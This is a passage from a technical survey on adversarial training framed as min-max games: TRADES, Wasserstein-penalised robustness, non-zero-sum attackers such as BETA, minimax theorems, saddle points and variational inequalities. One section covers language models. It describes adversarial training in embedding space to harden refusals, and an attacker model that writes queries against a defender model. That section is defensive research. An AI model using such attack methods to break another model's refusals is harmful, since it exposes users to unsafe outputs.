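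In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, raising 1/λ from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, with ε = 0.1, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. A larger CIFAR-10 network with 1/λ = 6 reached 56.6% under PGD and 84.9% on clean images, compared with 47.0% and 87.3% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Extending the attack on the larger network to 1,000 steps lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 56.4%.

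Running the same attack for more steps is a weak test, though. In a later comparison by Cevher and co-authors, using a smaller network, TRADES had higher accuracy than PGD training under 40-step PGD (47.8% vs. 45.9%) but lower accuracy under APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size (43.3% vs. 44.4%). *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) studies this kind of overestimate.

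The weight between the two terms can also be set automatically. In his thesis, Robey minimises the robust loss subject to a cap on the average clean loss, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training. Raising the cap lowered clean accuracy and raised robust accuracy, so the trade-off remains, but the user controls it by capping the clean loss, which is easy to measure.

### A penalty instead of a ball

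*Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) replaces the hard limit on δ with a penalty on distance from the original input. The penalty can make the inner problem easy to solve, whereas a hard limit does not simplify the loss surface inside the ball. The paper derives the penalised problem from distributionally robust optimisation, in which the adversary changes the whole data distribution instead of one input at a time.

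Let P be the data distribution and Q the adversary's replacement. The Wasserstein cost W(P, Q) is the smallest average of ½‖x′ − x‖² over all ways of moving the probability mass of P to form Q, with labels unchanged and ‖·‖ the Euclidean length. The adversary has a budget r:

max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ r of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

Now choose any β ≥ 0. For every Q within budget, β(r − W(P, Q)) is non-negative, so adding it to the objective can't lower the value. Dropping the budget constraint can't lower the maximum either. What remains is E_Q[L] − βW(P, Q) + βr, and without a budget the adversary can decide separately for each input where to send its mass. Moving an input by δ earns the loss at the new point and costs (β/2)‖δ‖². The result is

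max over Q with W(P, Q) ≤ r of E_Q[L] ≤ βr + E_P[ max over δ of { L(θ, x + δ, y) − (β/2)‖δ‖² } ]

Sinha and colleagues use a duality theorem to show that the two sides are equal at the best β. The equality holds even if the loss is not concave in the input, because the adversary can split the mass at one input among several destinations, which makes the expected loss linear in the transport plan.

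They then stop prescribing r, fix β and train on

min over θ of E[ max over δ of { L(θ, x + δ, y) − (β/2)‖δ‖² } ]

The adversary now has one budget for all inputs and uses it where it raises the loss most. Within the ball of perturbations δ of length at most ε, the loss is still at most the penalised maximum plus βε²/2. Sinha and colleagues develop this inequality into a certificate of robustness.

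#### When the inner problem becomes concave

The loss has smoothness constant s in the input if its gradient with respect to the input changes by at most s times the distance moved. If the loss is also twice differentiable, no eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives exceeds s. The penalty subtracts β from every eigenvalue, so they are all at most s − β. When β > s, the penalised loss is therefore strongly concave, curving downward in every direction at a rate of at least β − s. It has exactly one maximiser, and gradient ascent approaches it at a geometric rate.

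Because the maximiser is unique, Danskin's theorem implies that the gradient at the worst perturbation is the gradient of the penalised robust loss, so a small enough step against it lowers that loss. The maximiser moves by at most a constant divided by β − s for each unit of change in the weights θ.

For the linear classifier with w = (2, 1), s = ‖w‖²/4 = 1.25, because the second derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the margin is at most 1/4. At β = 2.5, the worst perturbation moves the first of the two data points, which has margin 1.25, by 0.34 and the second, which has margin 1.5, by 0.25. At β = 5, the distances are 0.12 and 0.10. An ℓ2 ball would let the adversary move both points equally far.

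In the example, the slope of the penalty equals the slope of the loss at the maximiser, so ‖δ‖ is the length of the loss gradient divided by β. Raising β until the problem is concave therefore shrinks the perturbations that the network trains against. Sinha and colleagues claim guarantees only for small to moderate robustness. For larger perturbations, β falls below s and their method becomes a heuristic like PGD.

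ReLU networks have no finite s because their gradients are discontinuous, and finding their worst perturbations is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is likely to exist. Sinha and colleagues use the exponential linear unit (ELU), a smooth substitute. On MNIST they set the penalty to about β = 0.74 in the notation used here, and the inner problem was strongly concave for 98% of the training images. Training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, which is similar to other adversarial methods. The network was at least as robust to imperceptible perturbations as networks trained with FGSM and PGD, but less robust to large ones.

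Besides concavity in δ, monotone theory requires the loss to be convex in θ. Sinha and colleagues note that under both conditions the problem becomes a monotone variational inequality. A linear classifier qualifies if its weights are bounded, say ‖w‖ ≤ R with β ≥ R²/4. A deep network doesn't qualify at any β, because the penalty doesn't change the curvature in θ. The penalty still gives convergence to approximate stationary points, at the same rate as ordinary non-convex training.

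### Optimising over maps and distributions

Solving the penalised problem produces one perturbation for each training input and nothing for a new one. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space*, instead look for a transport map T, a function that sends every input x to its perturbed version T(x). Leaving the label out of the notation, their problem is

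min over θ of max over T of E[ L(θ, T(x)) − (β/2)‖T(x) − x‖² ]

They write the penalty weight as 1/γ, so their γ is 1/β. When the data distribution has a density, Brenier's theorem from optimal transport guarantees that the adversary can do as well with a map T as by splitting mass. For fixed model weights, the problem separates into one maximisation per input, as before, with T(x) = x + δ.

The algorithm is different. Instead of finishing the search for T before each weight update, Cheng and colleagues take one gradient step on each:

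θ ← θ − η₁ E[ ∇θL(θ, T(x)) ]

T(x) ← T(x) + η₂ [ ∇ₓL(θ, T(x)) − β(T(x) − x) ]

The second step pushes each perturbed input towards higher loss while pulling it back towards its starting point. Meanwhile, a neural network learns the map T from the current pairs of x and T(x). After training, the network can perturb unseen inputs without a new search. The updates converged numerically in tests on simulated data, MNIST and CIFAR-10. The aim was mainly to generate worst-case samples for stress tests, rather than to achieve the highest robust accuracy.

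Cheng and colleagues also want to allow larger perturbations, for which β is too small to make the inner problem concave. They assume instead that each input has a unique worst perturbation and that the penalised loss satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. This condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least proportional to the gap between the penalised loss and its maximum, so the gradient can vanish only at a global maximum. Under these assumptions, they prove convergence to approximate stationary points. The assumptions are strong for a deep network with a small β, because they rule out the many separate peaks that Mądry and colleagues found inside the ball, although the penalty could remove some of those peaks.

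They also study the reversed problem, in which the adversary chooses T first and the classifier responds. The adversary then looks for the distribution on which even the best classifier does badly. Without convexity and concavity, the two problems can have different solutions, but they have the same stationary points.

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, keep the ball but choose a probability distribution q over the perturbations of each example:

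min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over qᵢ of { E[ L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ) ] + τH(qᵢ) }

The expectation is over δᵢ drawn from qᵢ, and H is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions. Without the entropy term, the adversary would put all its probability on the worst perturbation and the problem would reduce to ordinary adversarial training. The term makes the inner problem strictly concave in q for any network, because the expected loss is linear in q and the entropy is strictly concave. The solution has density proportional to exp(L(θ, x + δ, y)/τ) on the ball, so every high peak gets some probability, and the update to θ averages the gradients over them.

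Dong and colleagues lose this concavity in practice because they can't represent arbitrary distributions. One version of their method draws a Gaussian vector, squashes each coordinate into the interval from −1 to 1 and multiplies by ε. It then adjusts the Gaussian's means and variances by gradient ascent. Samples from the learned distributions were 1.95 apart on average, versus 1.56 for samples from PGD with random restarts, and about as damaging. Averaging over k samples at each step makes training roughly k times slower than PGD training, so another version uses a neural network to predict the distribution from the input.

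### Different objectives for attacker and defender

In all these objectives, the attacker maximises the same function that the defender minimises. In *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero-sum game*, Robey, Cevher and three co-authors argue that this is a mistake when the function is a surrogate loss. It makes sense for the defender to minimise an upper bound on the error, because a low bound means few errors, but an attacker who maximises the bound may raise it without causing any errors.

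Three classes are enough to show the flaw. Suppose that the first class is correct and the attacker can choose between two perturbations:

| Perturbation | Class probabilities | Cross-entropy | Margin of the best wrong class | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.40, 0.30, 0.30) | 0.916 | −0.288 | Correct |
| B | (0.45, 0.50, 0.05) | 0.799 | +0.105 | Wrong |

An attacker who maximises cross-entropy chooses perturbation A, which fails, even though perturbation B would have succeeded. This happens because cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, while the prediction depends on whether another class has a higher probability.

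A wrong prediction has a loss of at least log 2, or 0.69. A correct prediction among K classes gives the right class a probability of at least 1/K, so the loss is at most log K. Between these values, the loss doesn't determine whether the prediction is right. This interval widens as K grows, from 0.69 to 1.10 with three classes and from 0.69 to 2.30 with ten. With two classes it disappears, and the two attackers rank perturbations identically.

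Cevher and his co-authors let the attacker maximise the margin in the table. If fⱼ(x) is the network's score for class j before conversion to probabilities, the problem is

defender: min over θ of E[ L(θ, x + δ*, y) ]

attacker: δ* maximises, over δ in S, the largest value of fⱼ(x + δ) − f_y(x + δ) among the wrong classes j

If the attacker's maximum margin is positive, δ* causes an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation in the set does. This test is exact provided that the search finds the true maximum, which is as hard to guarantee for a deep network as it was with cross-entropy.

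The paper goes too far in claiming that the surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. The robust error is still at most ρ(θ)/0.69, so a low robust loss guarantees a low robust error. The margin attacker gives a tighter bound of the same kind, because the loss at δ* can't exceed the maximum loss. The criticism does apply when the worst-case loss is high, as it is for real CIFAR-10 networks.

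In the zero-sum version, δ* maximises the defender's loss, so by Danskin's theorem the weight update can omit the term for how δ* changes with θ. In the new formulation, δ* maximises the margin instead, so this term may not be zero. It is zero where δ* stays at one corner of the box as the weights change. The training algorithm holds δ* fixed whether or not the term is zero.

#### BETA and its results

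BETA ("best targeted attack") runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class to increase that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. With ten classes and ten steps per search, this takes 90 gradient evaluations, compared with 10 for PGD. BETA-AT is adversarial training with these perturbations.

The table gives results on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. "Best" is the checkpoint with the highest validation performance, and "last" is the checkpoint at the end of training. MART is a variant of adversarial training that treats misclassified examples differently.

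| Training method | Clean, best | 40-step PGD, best | 40-step PGD, last | APGD, best | APGD, last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% | 39.5% | 44.4% | 42.6% |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.8% | 48.4% | 41.6% | 45.0% | 42.9% |
| BETA-AT, 5 steps | 87.0% | 43.9% | 42.6% | 41.4% | 41.0% |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% | 45.0% | 44.3% | 44.1% |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

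At the best checkpoint, ten-step BETA-AT is about as robust as PGD training and slightly more accurate on clean images. Its advantage is clearer at the end of training, when PGD training and MART have lost six or seven points of accuracy under PGD attack and BETA-AT has lost almost nothing. Cevher and his co-authors conclude that robust overfitting comes from the wrong choice of surrogate. The evidence is suggestive, but the size of the effect depends on the attack. Under APGD, PGD training loses less than two points. Its final network is even more accurate under APGD than under 40-step PGD, so APGD was not the stronger attack there. Early stopping recovers most of the difference without extra computation.

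BETA measures robustness very well. AutoAttack, the standard test on public leaderboards, combines four attacks with 100 iterations and five restarts. On nine leading CIFAR-10 networks, BETA came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack with 30 steps and no restarts. APGD-T, an existing attack that also targets particular wrong classes, did as well or marginally better on all nine with the same number of steps. These results support the idea of targeting classes more than BETA in particular.

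Even with two classes, driving the robust surrogate risk to its minimum does not always drive the robust error to its minimum. Losses for which it always does are called adversarially consistent. For these losses, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) proves that the excess robust error is at most a constant times the excess surrogate risk. Convex losses, including the logistic loss, can have such a guarantee only for particular data distributions, and the paper gives a bound for those cases.

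### Language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an adversary can't change its input by a small amount as with a pixel. But the model's first layer turns each token into a vector called an embedding, and adversarial training can perturb these vectors. If e(x) is the sequence of embeddings of a harmful request and y is a refusal, the objective is

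min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of −log p_θ(y | e(x) + δ) ]

PGD can search for δ as it does for images. The latent-space version adds δ to the activations of a later layer. Both versions need a second loss term for ordinary requests, because a model that refused everything would minimise the loss above. The perturbed vectors usually don't correspond to any real text, and a reworded request can lie far outside the ball, so a low loss doesn't bound the success rate of text attacks.

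*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) keeps the text discrete and trains a second language model as the attacker. The attacker ρ writes a query and the defender π writes a reply. As in Cevher and his co-authors' formulation, each has its own objective, here a reward R minus a penalty for drifting away from a fixed reference model:

defender: max over π of E[R_def] − c·KL(π‖π_ref)

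attacker: max over ρ of E[R_att] − c·KL(ρ‖ρ_ref)

For a fixed query, the expected reward is linear in the defender's reply probabilities and the KL penalty is strictly convex. The defender therefore has a single best response, with probabilities proportional to π_ref·exp(R_def/c). The paper derives from this formula a training loss like the one used in direct preference optimisation, a common method for fine-tuning language models, and draws the queries from the attacker as it trains. As with Dong and colleagues' distributions, the problem is concave in the probabilities but not in the weights of the network that produces them.

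## When the robust objective has a saddle point

An attacker can usually study the finished network, so the min-max value is the loss that matters. At a saddle point, the robust weights are also the best weights for one fixed set of perturbed data. If the min-max value is higher than the max-min value, an attacker who responds to the weights can force a higher loss on the defender than any fixed set of perturbed data can.

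### Why the order of play matters

*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) shows the difference with a small example. Half the inputs have label −1 and lie at 0. The other half have label +1 and are split equally between the points −1 and 1. The attacker can move any input by up to 1. The defender has only two classifiers, one that predicts +1 below −1/2 and one that predicts +1 above 1/2.

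An attacker who sees the chosen classifier can make it misclassify every input by moving the inputs at 0 to the side it labels +1 and the inputs at −1 and 1 to 0. The min-max error is therefore 100%. An attacker who has to commit before the classifier is chosen does best to move the inputs at −1 and 1 to 0, and each input at 0 to −1 or 1 with equal probability. Either classifier then has a 75% error, so the duality gap is 25 percentage points.

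The gap closes if the defender also tosses a coin for each input to choose between the two classifiers. The attacker knows the probabilities but not the outcome, and can't push the error above 75%.

The gap also closes if the defender can choose from more classifiers. A classifier that always predicts −1 has 50% error whatever the attacker does. The attacker can guarantee 50% error by moving every input to 0, where nothing distinguishes the classes. These two choices form a saddle point without randomness.

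In a game where one side's loss is the other's gain, a saddle point is called a Nash equilibrium. The equilibrium is pure if both sides make definite choices and mixed if they randomise.

### The theorems of von Neumann and Sion

John von Neumann proved the first minimax theorem in 1928. It covers games in which each side has finitely many options and may randomise. If A is the table of losses, and p and q are the probabilities with which the two sides choose their options, then

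min over p of max over q of pᵀAq = max over q of min over p of pᵀAq

Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958 covers continuous choices. Let θ range over a convex set and δ over another, at least one of them compact (closed and bounded, in finite dimensions). The function f(θ, δ) must satisfy two conditions:

- For each δ, it is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in θ. Quasi-convex means that on any line segment f never exceeds the larger of its two end values.
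- For each θ, it is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in δ, so that on any segment f never falls below the smaller end value.

The min-max and max-min values are then equal, with infima and suprema in place of any minima and maxima that f does not attain. If both sets are compact, f also has a saddle point.

A deep network meets some of these conditions. Its loss is normally continuous, which implies both kinds of semicontinuity, and a norm ball is convex and compact. Quasi-convexity in the weights fails even for tiny networks. A network with two hidden units can compute |x| as max(0, x) + max(0, −x), with input weights 1 and −1. Swapping the two units gives the weights −1 and 1 and the same function. Halfway between these settings, both weights are 0 and the network outputs 0 for every input. If the target is |x|, the loss is higher there than at either setting. Quasi-concavity in the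 perturbation also fails, since Mądry and colleagues measured a lower loss halfway between two PGD end points than at either one.

Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a function that breaks them can still have a saddle point. Linear classifiers are an example.

### Linear classifiers with an ℓ2 ball

With logistic loss, the joint objective for a linear classifier is

f(θ, δ) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) + b)))

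The average logistic loss f is convex in θ = (w, b). With a single training example, it is also quasi-concave in δ, because it is an increasing function of the linear quantity −y(w·δ). With two examples, quasi-concavity fails. Suppose both examples have the same margin. Raising one margin and lowering the other by the same amount increases the average loss, whichever one is raised, because the logistic loss is strictly convex in the margin. The midpoint of these two changes leaves both margins as they were, so its loss is lower than at either endpoint. Sion's theorem therefore doesn't apply to f, but a direct argument works.

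1. Suppose that θ* = (w*, b*) minimises the robust objective ρ and that w* is not zero.
2. The worst δᵢ makes yᵢ(w*·δᵢ) as small as possible within the ball of radius ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the lowest value is −ε‖w*‖₂, and only δᵢ* = −yᵢεw*/‖w*‖₂ attains it. Each worst perturbation is therefore unique.
3. By Danskin's theorem, ρ is then differentiable at θ*, with gradient ∇θf(θ*, δ*). This gradient is zero because θ* is a minimum.
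4. With δ* held fixed, f is convex in θ, so a point with zero gradient is a global minimum. Hence θ* is also the best response to δ*.

The pair (θ*, δ*) is therefore a saddle point. If the weights must stay in a convex set, the gradient may be nonzero, but its inner product with every direction that stays in the set is non-negative. Convexity then still implies that the pair is a saddle point.

For example, take one feature, no constant b and four examples, three with yx = 1 and one with yx = −1. Ordinary logistic regression gives w = log 3, or about 1.10. Robust training with ε = 0.2 gives about 0.75. At this weight, the worst attack moves every input by 0.2 against its label, so yx becomes 0.8 for three examples and −1.2 for the fourth. Ordinary logistic regression on those four moved inputs also gives about 0.75, so a trainer who knew them in advance could have found the robust weight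 by training on that fixed data set alone.

The argument assumes that a minimum exists. If a linear classifier can separate all the perturbed data, scaling up its weights drives the loss towards zero without reaching it. The min-max and max-min values are then both zero, but no finite weights attain them. Bounding or penalising the weights restores a minimum.

If w* = 0, every perturbation gives the same loss and step 2 fails. With an ℓ∞ ball, ties occur whenever a single weight is zero, because the attacker can change that feature without affecting the loss. A saddle point still exists, but the attacker has to choose the right perturbation among those that tie. At the minimum, some convex combination of the gradients with respect to w at the tied perturbations must be zero. Otherwise, a step against the shortest combination would lower the robust loss. The tied perturbations form a convex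 set on which every margin is constant, so the gradient changes linearly with δ. One of these perturbations therefore has zero gradient and forms a saddle point with w*.

### When alternating best responses cycle

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studies a game in which the choice among ties is central. The defender chooses a linear classifier w to minimise the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − margin), plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖₂². The attacker can perturb each input within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. Given the label y, the features are independent and feature j has mean yμⱼ. Feature j is non-robust if |μⱼ| ≤ ε, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its average association with the label.

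Balcan and colleagues prove that a pure equilibrium exists, that every equilibrium has the same classifier, and that this classifier puts zero weight on all non-robust features. In the equilibrium they construct, the attacker moves robust features by the full ε but moves each non-robust feature by −yμⱼ. This makes the non-robust feature's mean zero for both labels, so using it doesn't help the classifier.

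They then consider a version of adversarial training in which each side plays an exact best response to the other's last move, and the attacker always uses the standard formula −yε·sign(w). If a non-robust feature has a nonzero weight, its next weight is either zero or has the opposite sign.

A case with one feature, x = 0.3y, ε = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, makes the cycle explicit:

| Current weight | Attack | Attacked input | Best new weight |
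|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.5y | −0.2y | −2 |
| −2 | +0.5y | 0.8y | 1.25 |

The weights alternate forever between 1.25 and −2, and at both values the attacker can make every prediction wrong. The equilibrium weight is 0, which makes the classifier useless when there is only one feature. If there were also robust features, the defender would rely on those. Balcan and colleagues prove that the weights also fail to converge for a family of distributions with one robust feature and many weak non-robust ones, if λ and the number of non-robust features are large enough.

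In a simulation with 2,000 features, alternating training reached 100% accuracy on clean data and 0% under attack. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimising over w alone gave 70% on both. A classifier using only the one robust feature should also achieve 70%, because that feature agreed with the label 70% of the time.

This failure comes from the exact best responses, but ordinary adversarial training takes only one gradient step after each attack. Balcan and colleagues tested alternating training on telling 0s from 1s in MNIST and found that, with one step per attack, it was about as robust as minimising the substituted loss. A second step lowered its robust accuracy by about 10 points, and a third by almost 20. Danskin's theorem explains the match at one step, which they call surprising. The gradient of an active hinge loss with δ fixed at −yε·sign(w)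 is −yx + ε·sign(w), which is also the gradient of the substituted loss. The two methods differ only when the defender takes further steps against an outdated attack.

### Arbitrary classifiers

For classifiers that need not be linear, the published theorems seem at first to conflict. In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues prove that no pure equilibrium exists. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, prove that one does. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) extend that result to surrogate losses in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*. Meunier and colleagues prove that the duality gap is zero if the defender may randomise. The theorems allow different classifiers and different attackers:

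| Theorem | Classifiers | Attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinot and colleagues | Sign of any continuous function | Pays a penalty for moving inputs | No pure equilibrium |
| Pydi and Jog | Any decision region | Moves freely within the ball | Pure equilibrium |
| Frank and Niles-Weed | Any Borel function | Moves freely and may split the mass at a point | Saddle point with a deterministic classifier |
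| Meunier and colleagues | Random draws from any set of models | Moves freely and may randomise | Zero duality gap |

#### Penalised and unpenalised attackers

Suppose that the labels 1 and −1 are equally likely, that inputs with label y have a normal distribution with mean y and standard deviation 1, and that ε = 0.5. The classifier that predicts the sign of x misclassifies 15.9% of inputs when they are clean and 30.9% under attack. An attacker can reach 30.9% in many ways, because it only has to push the correctly classified inputs within 0.5 of the boundary across it. One way is to move every input by 0.5 towards the other class. The class means are then 0.5 and −0.5, and the best boundary is still at 0, so the defender has no reason to change and this attack and classifier form a pure equilibrium.

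Pinot and colleagues consider such an equilibrium trivial and unrealistic, since the attacker moves inputs even when this achieves nothing. They subtract a penalty from the attacker's objective, proportional either to the share of inputs moved or to the average distance moved. With the first penalty, the attacker moves only correctly classified inputs near the boundary and sends them just across it. The strip between 0 and 0.5 then contains no inputs with label +1, but the misclassified inputs with label −1 remain there. The defender's best response is to label the strip −1. This moves the boundary, and the attacker changes the attack in response. The penalty breaks the ties that made an equilibrium possible, as the fixed sign formula did in Balcan and colleagues' game. Standard adversarial training has no such penalty, so this non-existence theorem does not apply to it directly.

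#### Existence for all functions

In Pydi and Jog's theorem, the defender can label any region of the input space +1 and wants to minimise the error rate. The attacker replaces each class's input distribution with another, moving no mass further than ε. Pydi and Jog show that the game's value is the largest error rate, over all such pairs of distributions, of the best classifier for each pair. Frank and Niles-Weed's restatement of the theorem assumes that both class distributions have densities.

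Frank and Niles-Weed drop that assumption and replace the error rate with E[φ(y·f(x))], where φ is any non-negative, non-increasing, lower semicontinuous loss that tends to zero as the margin grows. The loss φ need not be convex. To use convex duality anyway, they treat the losses h₁(x) and h₀(x) that the classifier incurs at x under the two labels as separate unknowns. These must satisfy

ηh₁(x) + (1 − η)h₀(x) ≥ C(η) for every η between 0 and 1

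where C(η) is the lowest expected loss that any prediction can achieve when the label is +1 with probability η. The relaxed problem is convex, and Frank and Niles-Weed then show that an actual classifier attains its minimum.

Frank and Niles-Weed also show that a classifier and an attack are both optimal exactly when the attack is a worst attack on the classifier and the classifier has the lowest possible expected loss at almost every point of the attacked distribution. Every optimal attack is therefore a worst attack on every optimal classifier. They suggest that this is one reason adversarial examples made for one network often fool another. Real networks may be far from optimal, however, so the explanation may not apply to them. Computing an optimal attack remains an open problem.

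The result for surrogates implies that the error rate has no duality gap either. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) applies that result to a surrogate that is never below the error count and has the same lowest expected value at every η. The robust error then lies between two quantities that are equal by the surrogate theorem.

A neural network of fixed size can't represent every function, and the two-classifier example shows that restricting the defender's choices can create a gap between the min-max and max-min values. This gap has a simple bound. Let V be the value of the game when the defender may use any function. Restricting the defender can't lower the max-min value below V. If the best network has a robust loss of V + 0.1, then the min-max value is V + 0.1, the max-min value lies between V and V + 0.1, and the gap is at most 0.1. The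 bound applies to binary classification with an attacker who may choose any reachable distribution. It doesn't provide a way to find the best network.

#### Randomised classifiers

Meunier and colleagues assume almost nothing about the model. The loss must be non-negative, bounded and upper semicontinuous in the input. The error count of a network with continuous activations meets these conditions. The defender chooses a probability distribution over weights, and the attacker chooses a distribution over perturbed data. The expected loss is linear in each distribution, and the attacker's set is convex and compact, so the duality gap is zero by a minimax theorem of Ky Fan. An exact mixed equilibrium exists if the set of weights is compact and the loss is lower semicontinuous in the weights. Otherwise, the defender can come arbitrarily close to one.

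Randomising is unnecessary if the loss is convex in the weights and the set of weights is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the weights then does at least as well as the random mixture against every attack. Deep networks lack this convexity, so the defender may need a mixture. The zero duality gap doesn't make a good mixture easy to find. Even when the mixture is over a finite list of given classifiers, computing the worst attack on it is usually NP-hard.

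Meunier and colleagues trained mixtures of networks on CIFAR-10 and gained a little over one point of robust accuracy compared with ordinary adversarial training. Two networks took about four times as long to train as one, and four networks took twelve times as long. Pinot and colleagues report a much larger gain from their mixture, with 55% accuracy compared with 42% under a PGD attack adapted to the mixture. Both results depend on the attack finding the worst perturbations, which is harder against a mixture, so the benefit of randomising real networks is uncertain.

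#### A dual formula for the cost of robustness

In *Duality for the Adversarial Total Variation* (2026), Bungert and Schmitt study the part of the robust error that the attacker adds. For labels 0 and 1 and a classifier u with values between 0 and 1, the robust risk is the ordinary risk E|u(x) − y| plus ε times

TV(u) = (1/ε) E[ max over x′ within ε of x of |u(x′) − y| − |u(x) − y| ]

If u takes only the values 0 and 1, ε·TV(u) is the boundary error from TRADES. Bungert and Schmitt write TV(u) as a supremum over "random walks", which assign to each input a probability distribution on the ball around it, much like a randomised attack. For continuous functions that vanish at infinity, some random walk attains the supremum, and the walks that attain it give all the subgradients of TV. For bounded functions that may be discontinuous, usually no random walk attains it.

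This handles ties directly. Gradient-based training in effect assumes that the worst perturbation is unique, which Bungert and Schmitt consider too strong for most real problems. Similar dual formulas led to reliable algorithms for removing noise from images, and the same approach might work here. But although TV is convex in the values of the function u, a deep network's values are not linear in its weights, so the convexity doesn't carry over to training.

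### Local minimax points

For a deterministic deep network, none of these theorems guarantees a saddle point in the weights. Chi Jin, Praneeth Netrapalli and Michael Jordan proposed a weaker target in 2019 that keeps the order of play. A pair (θ*, δ*) is a local minimax point if there are a radius r₀ > 0 and a function h, with h(r) → 0 as r → 0, such that for every r ≤ r₀ and all θ and δ within r of θ* and δ*,

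f(θ*, δ) ≤ f(θ*, δ*) ≤ max over δ′ within h(r) of δ* of f(θ, δ′)

The first inequality means that no small change to the perturbation raises the loss. The second means that no small change to the weights lowers the loss once the attacker has adjusted slightly in response. At a saddle point, the weights must be optimal even if the perturbation stays fixed.

The function f = −θ² + 4θδ − 2δ², with both variables between −1 and 1, has a local minimax point at (0, 0) but no saddle point. For a given θ, the attacker's best choice is δ = θ, which gives a loss of θ², so θ = 0 is best for the defender. But if δ stayed at 0, the loss would be −θ², and the defender could lower it by moving θ away from 0.

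If θ* is a local minimum of the robust loss and each worst perturbation at θ* is unique, then θ* and those perturbations form a local minimax point, because a small change in the weights changes the worst perturbations only slightly. This applies to the penalised objective of Sinha and colleagues when the penalty is large enough to make the inner problem strongly concave.

Ties between distant perturbations can break the link. In the earlier example f = (θ − δ)², δ = 1 and δ = −1 tie at the robust optimum θ = 0. Starting from (0, 1), the defender can lower the loss by moving θ towards 1, because the attacker's best reply is to jump to δ = −1 and the definition allows only small changes in δ. This function has no local minimax point. The PGD experiments of Mądry and colleagues suggest that image networks have many such near-ties. Even where a local minimax point exists, its perturbations are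 only local maxima, so a more damaging one may lie elsewhere in the ball.

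## Writing the robust objective as a variational inequality

Checking directly that a pair (θ*, δ*) is a saddle point requires comparing its loss with the loss at every other choice of weights and of perturbations. First-order conditions are easier to check because they use only the gradients at the pair itself. A variational inequality (VI) combines the defender's and the attacker's first-order conditions into one. If the operator in the inequality is monotone, the solutions are exactly the saddle points. Otherwise, a solution satisfies the first-order conditions but may not be a saddle point.

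### Combining the first-order conditions

Suppose that a differentiable function g on the interval [a, b] has its minimum at x*. If x* is inside the interval, the slope g′(x*) is zero. At the left end the slope may also be positive, because x can't move further left, and at the right end it may be negative. One inequality covers all three cases:

g′(x*)(x − x*) ≥ 0 for every x in [a, b]

The same reasoning works in higher dimensions. Let f(θ, δ) be the average loss over n examples, where θ lies in a convex set Θ, δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ), and each δᵢ lies in a convex perturbation set S. If θ* is a best response to δ* and δ* is a best response to θ*, then

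⟨∇θ f(θ*, δ*), θ − θ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every θ in Θ

⟨−∇δ f(θ*, δ*), δ − δ*⟩ ≥ 0 for every allowed δ

The second line has a minus sign because the attacker maximises f. Now stack the weights and all n perturbations into one vector z = (θ, δ₁, …, δₙ), let Z = Θ × S × … × S, and define

F(z) = (∇θ f(z), −∇δ f(z))

Adding the two conditions gives the variational inequality:

⟨F(z*), z − z*⟩ ≥ 0 for every z in Z

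The summed inequality still implies each of the separate conditions. Setting δ = δ* recovers the defender's condition, and setting θ = θ* recovers the attacker's. Changing only one δᵢ gives the condition for that example. These substitutions are allowed because Z is a product, so the choice of weights doesn't restrict the choice of perturbations.

Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018), in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*, derive the inequality this way for two networks, one that generates images and one trained to distinguish them from real ones. Their derivation also covers players with different objectives. For the margin-maximising attacker of Cevher and his co-authors, the second part of F is minus the gradient of the margin rather than of the loss.

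For the ℓ∞ ball, the attacker's condition applies to each coordinate of each δᵢ separately. The derivative of the loss with respect to a coordinate must be zero if the coordinate is strictly between −ε and ε, non-negative if it is at ε, and non-positive if it is at −ε. A PGD search that has converged meets this condition, whether or not it has found the worst perturbation.

Sedlmayer, Nguyen and Bot (2023), in *A Fast Optimistic Method for Monotone Variational Inequalities*, use an equivalent form. If P is the projection onto Z, then z* solves the VI exactly when

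z* = P(z* − F(z*))

The right-hand side is one step of projected gradient descent ascent, descending in the weights and ascending in the perturbations, so a solution is a point that this step leaves unchanged. The distance between z and P(z − F(z)), called the natural residual, measures how far z is from satisfying the conditions.

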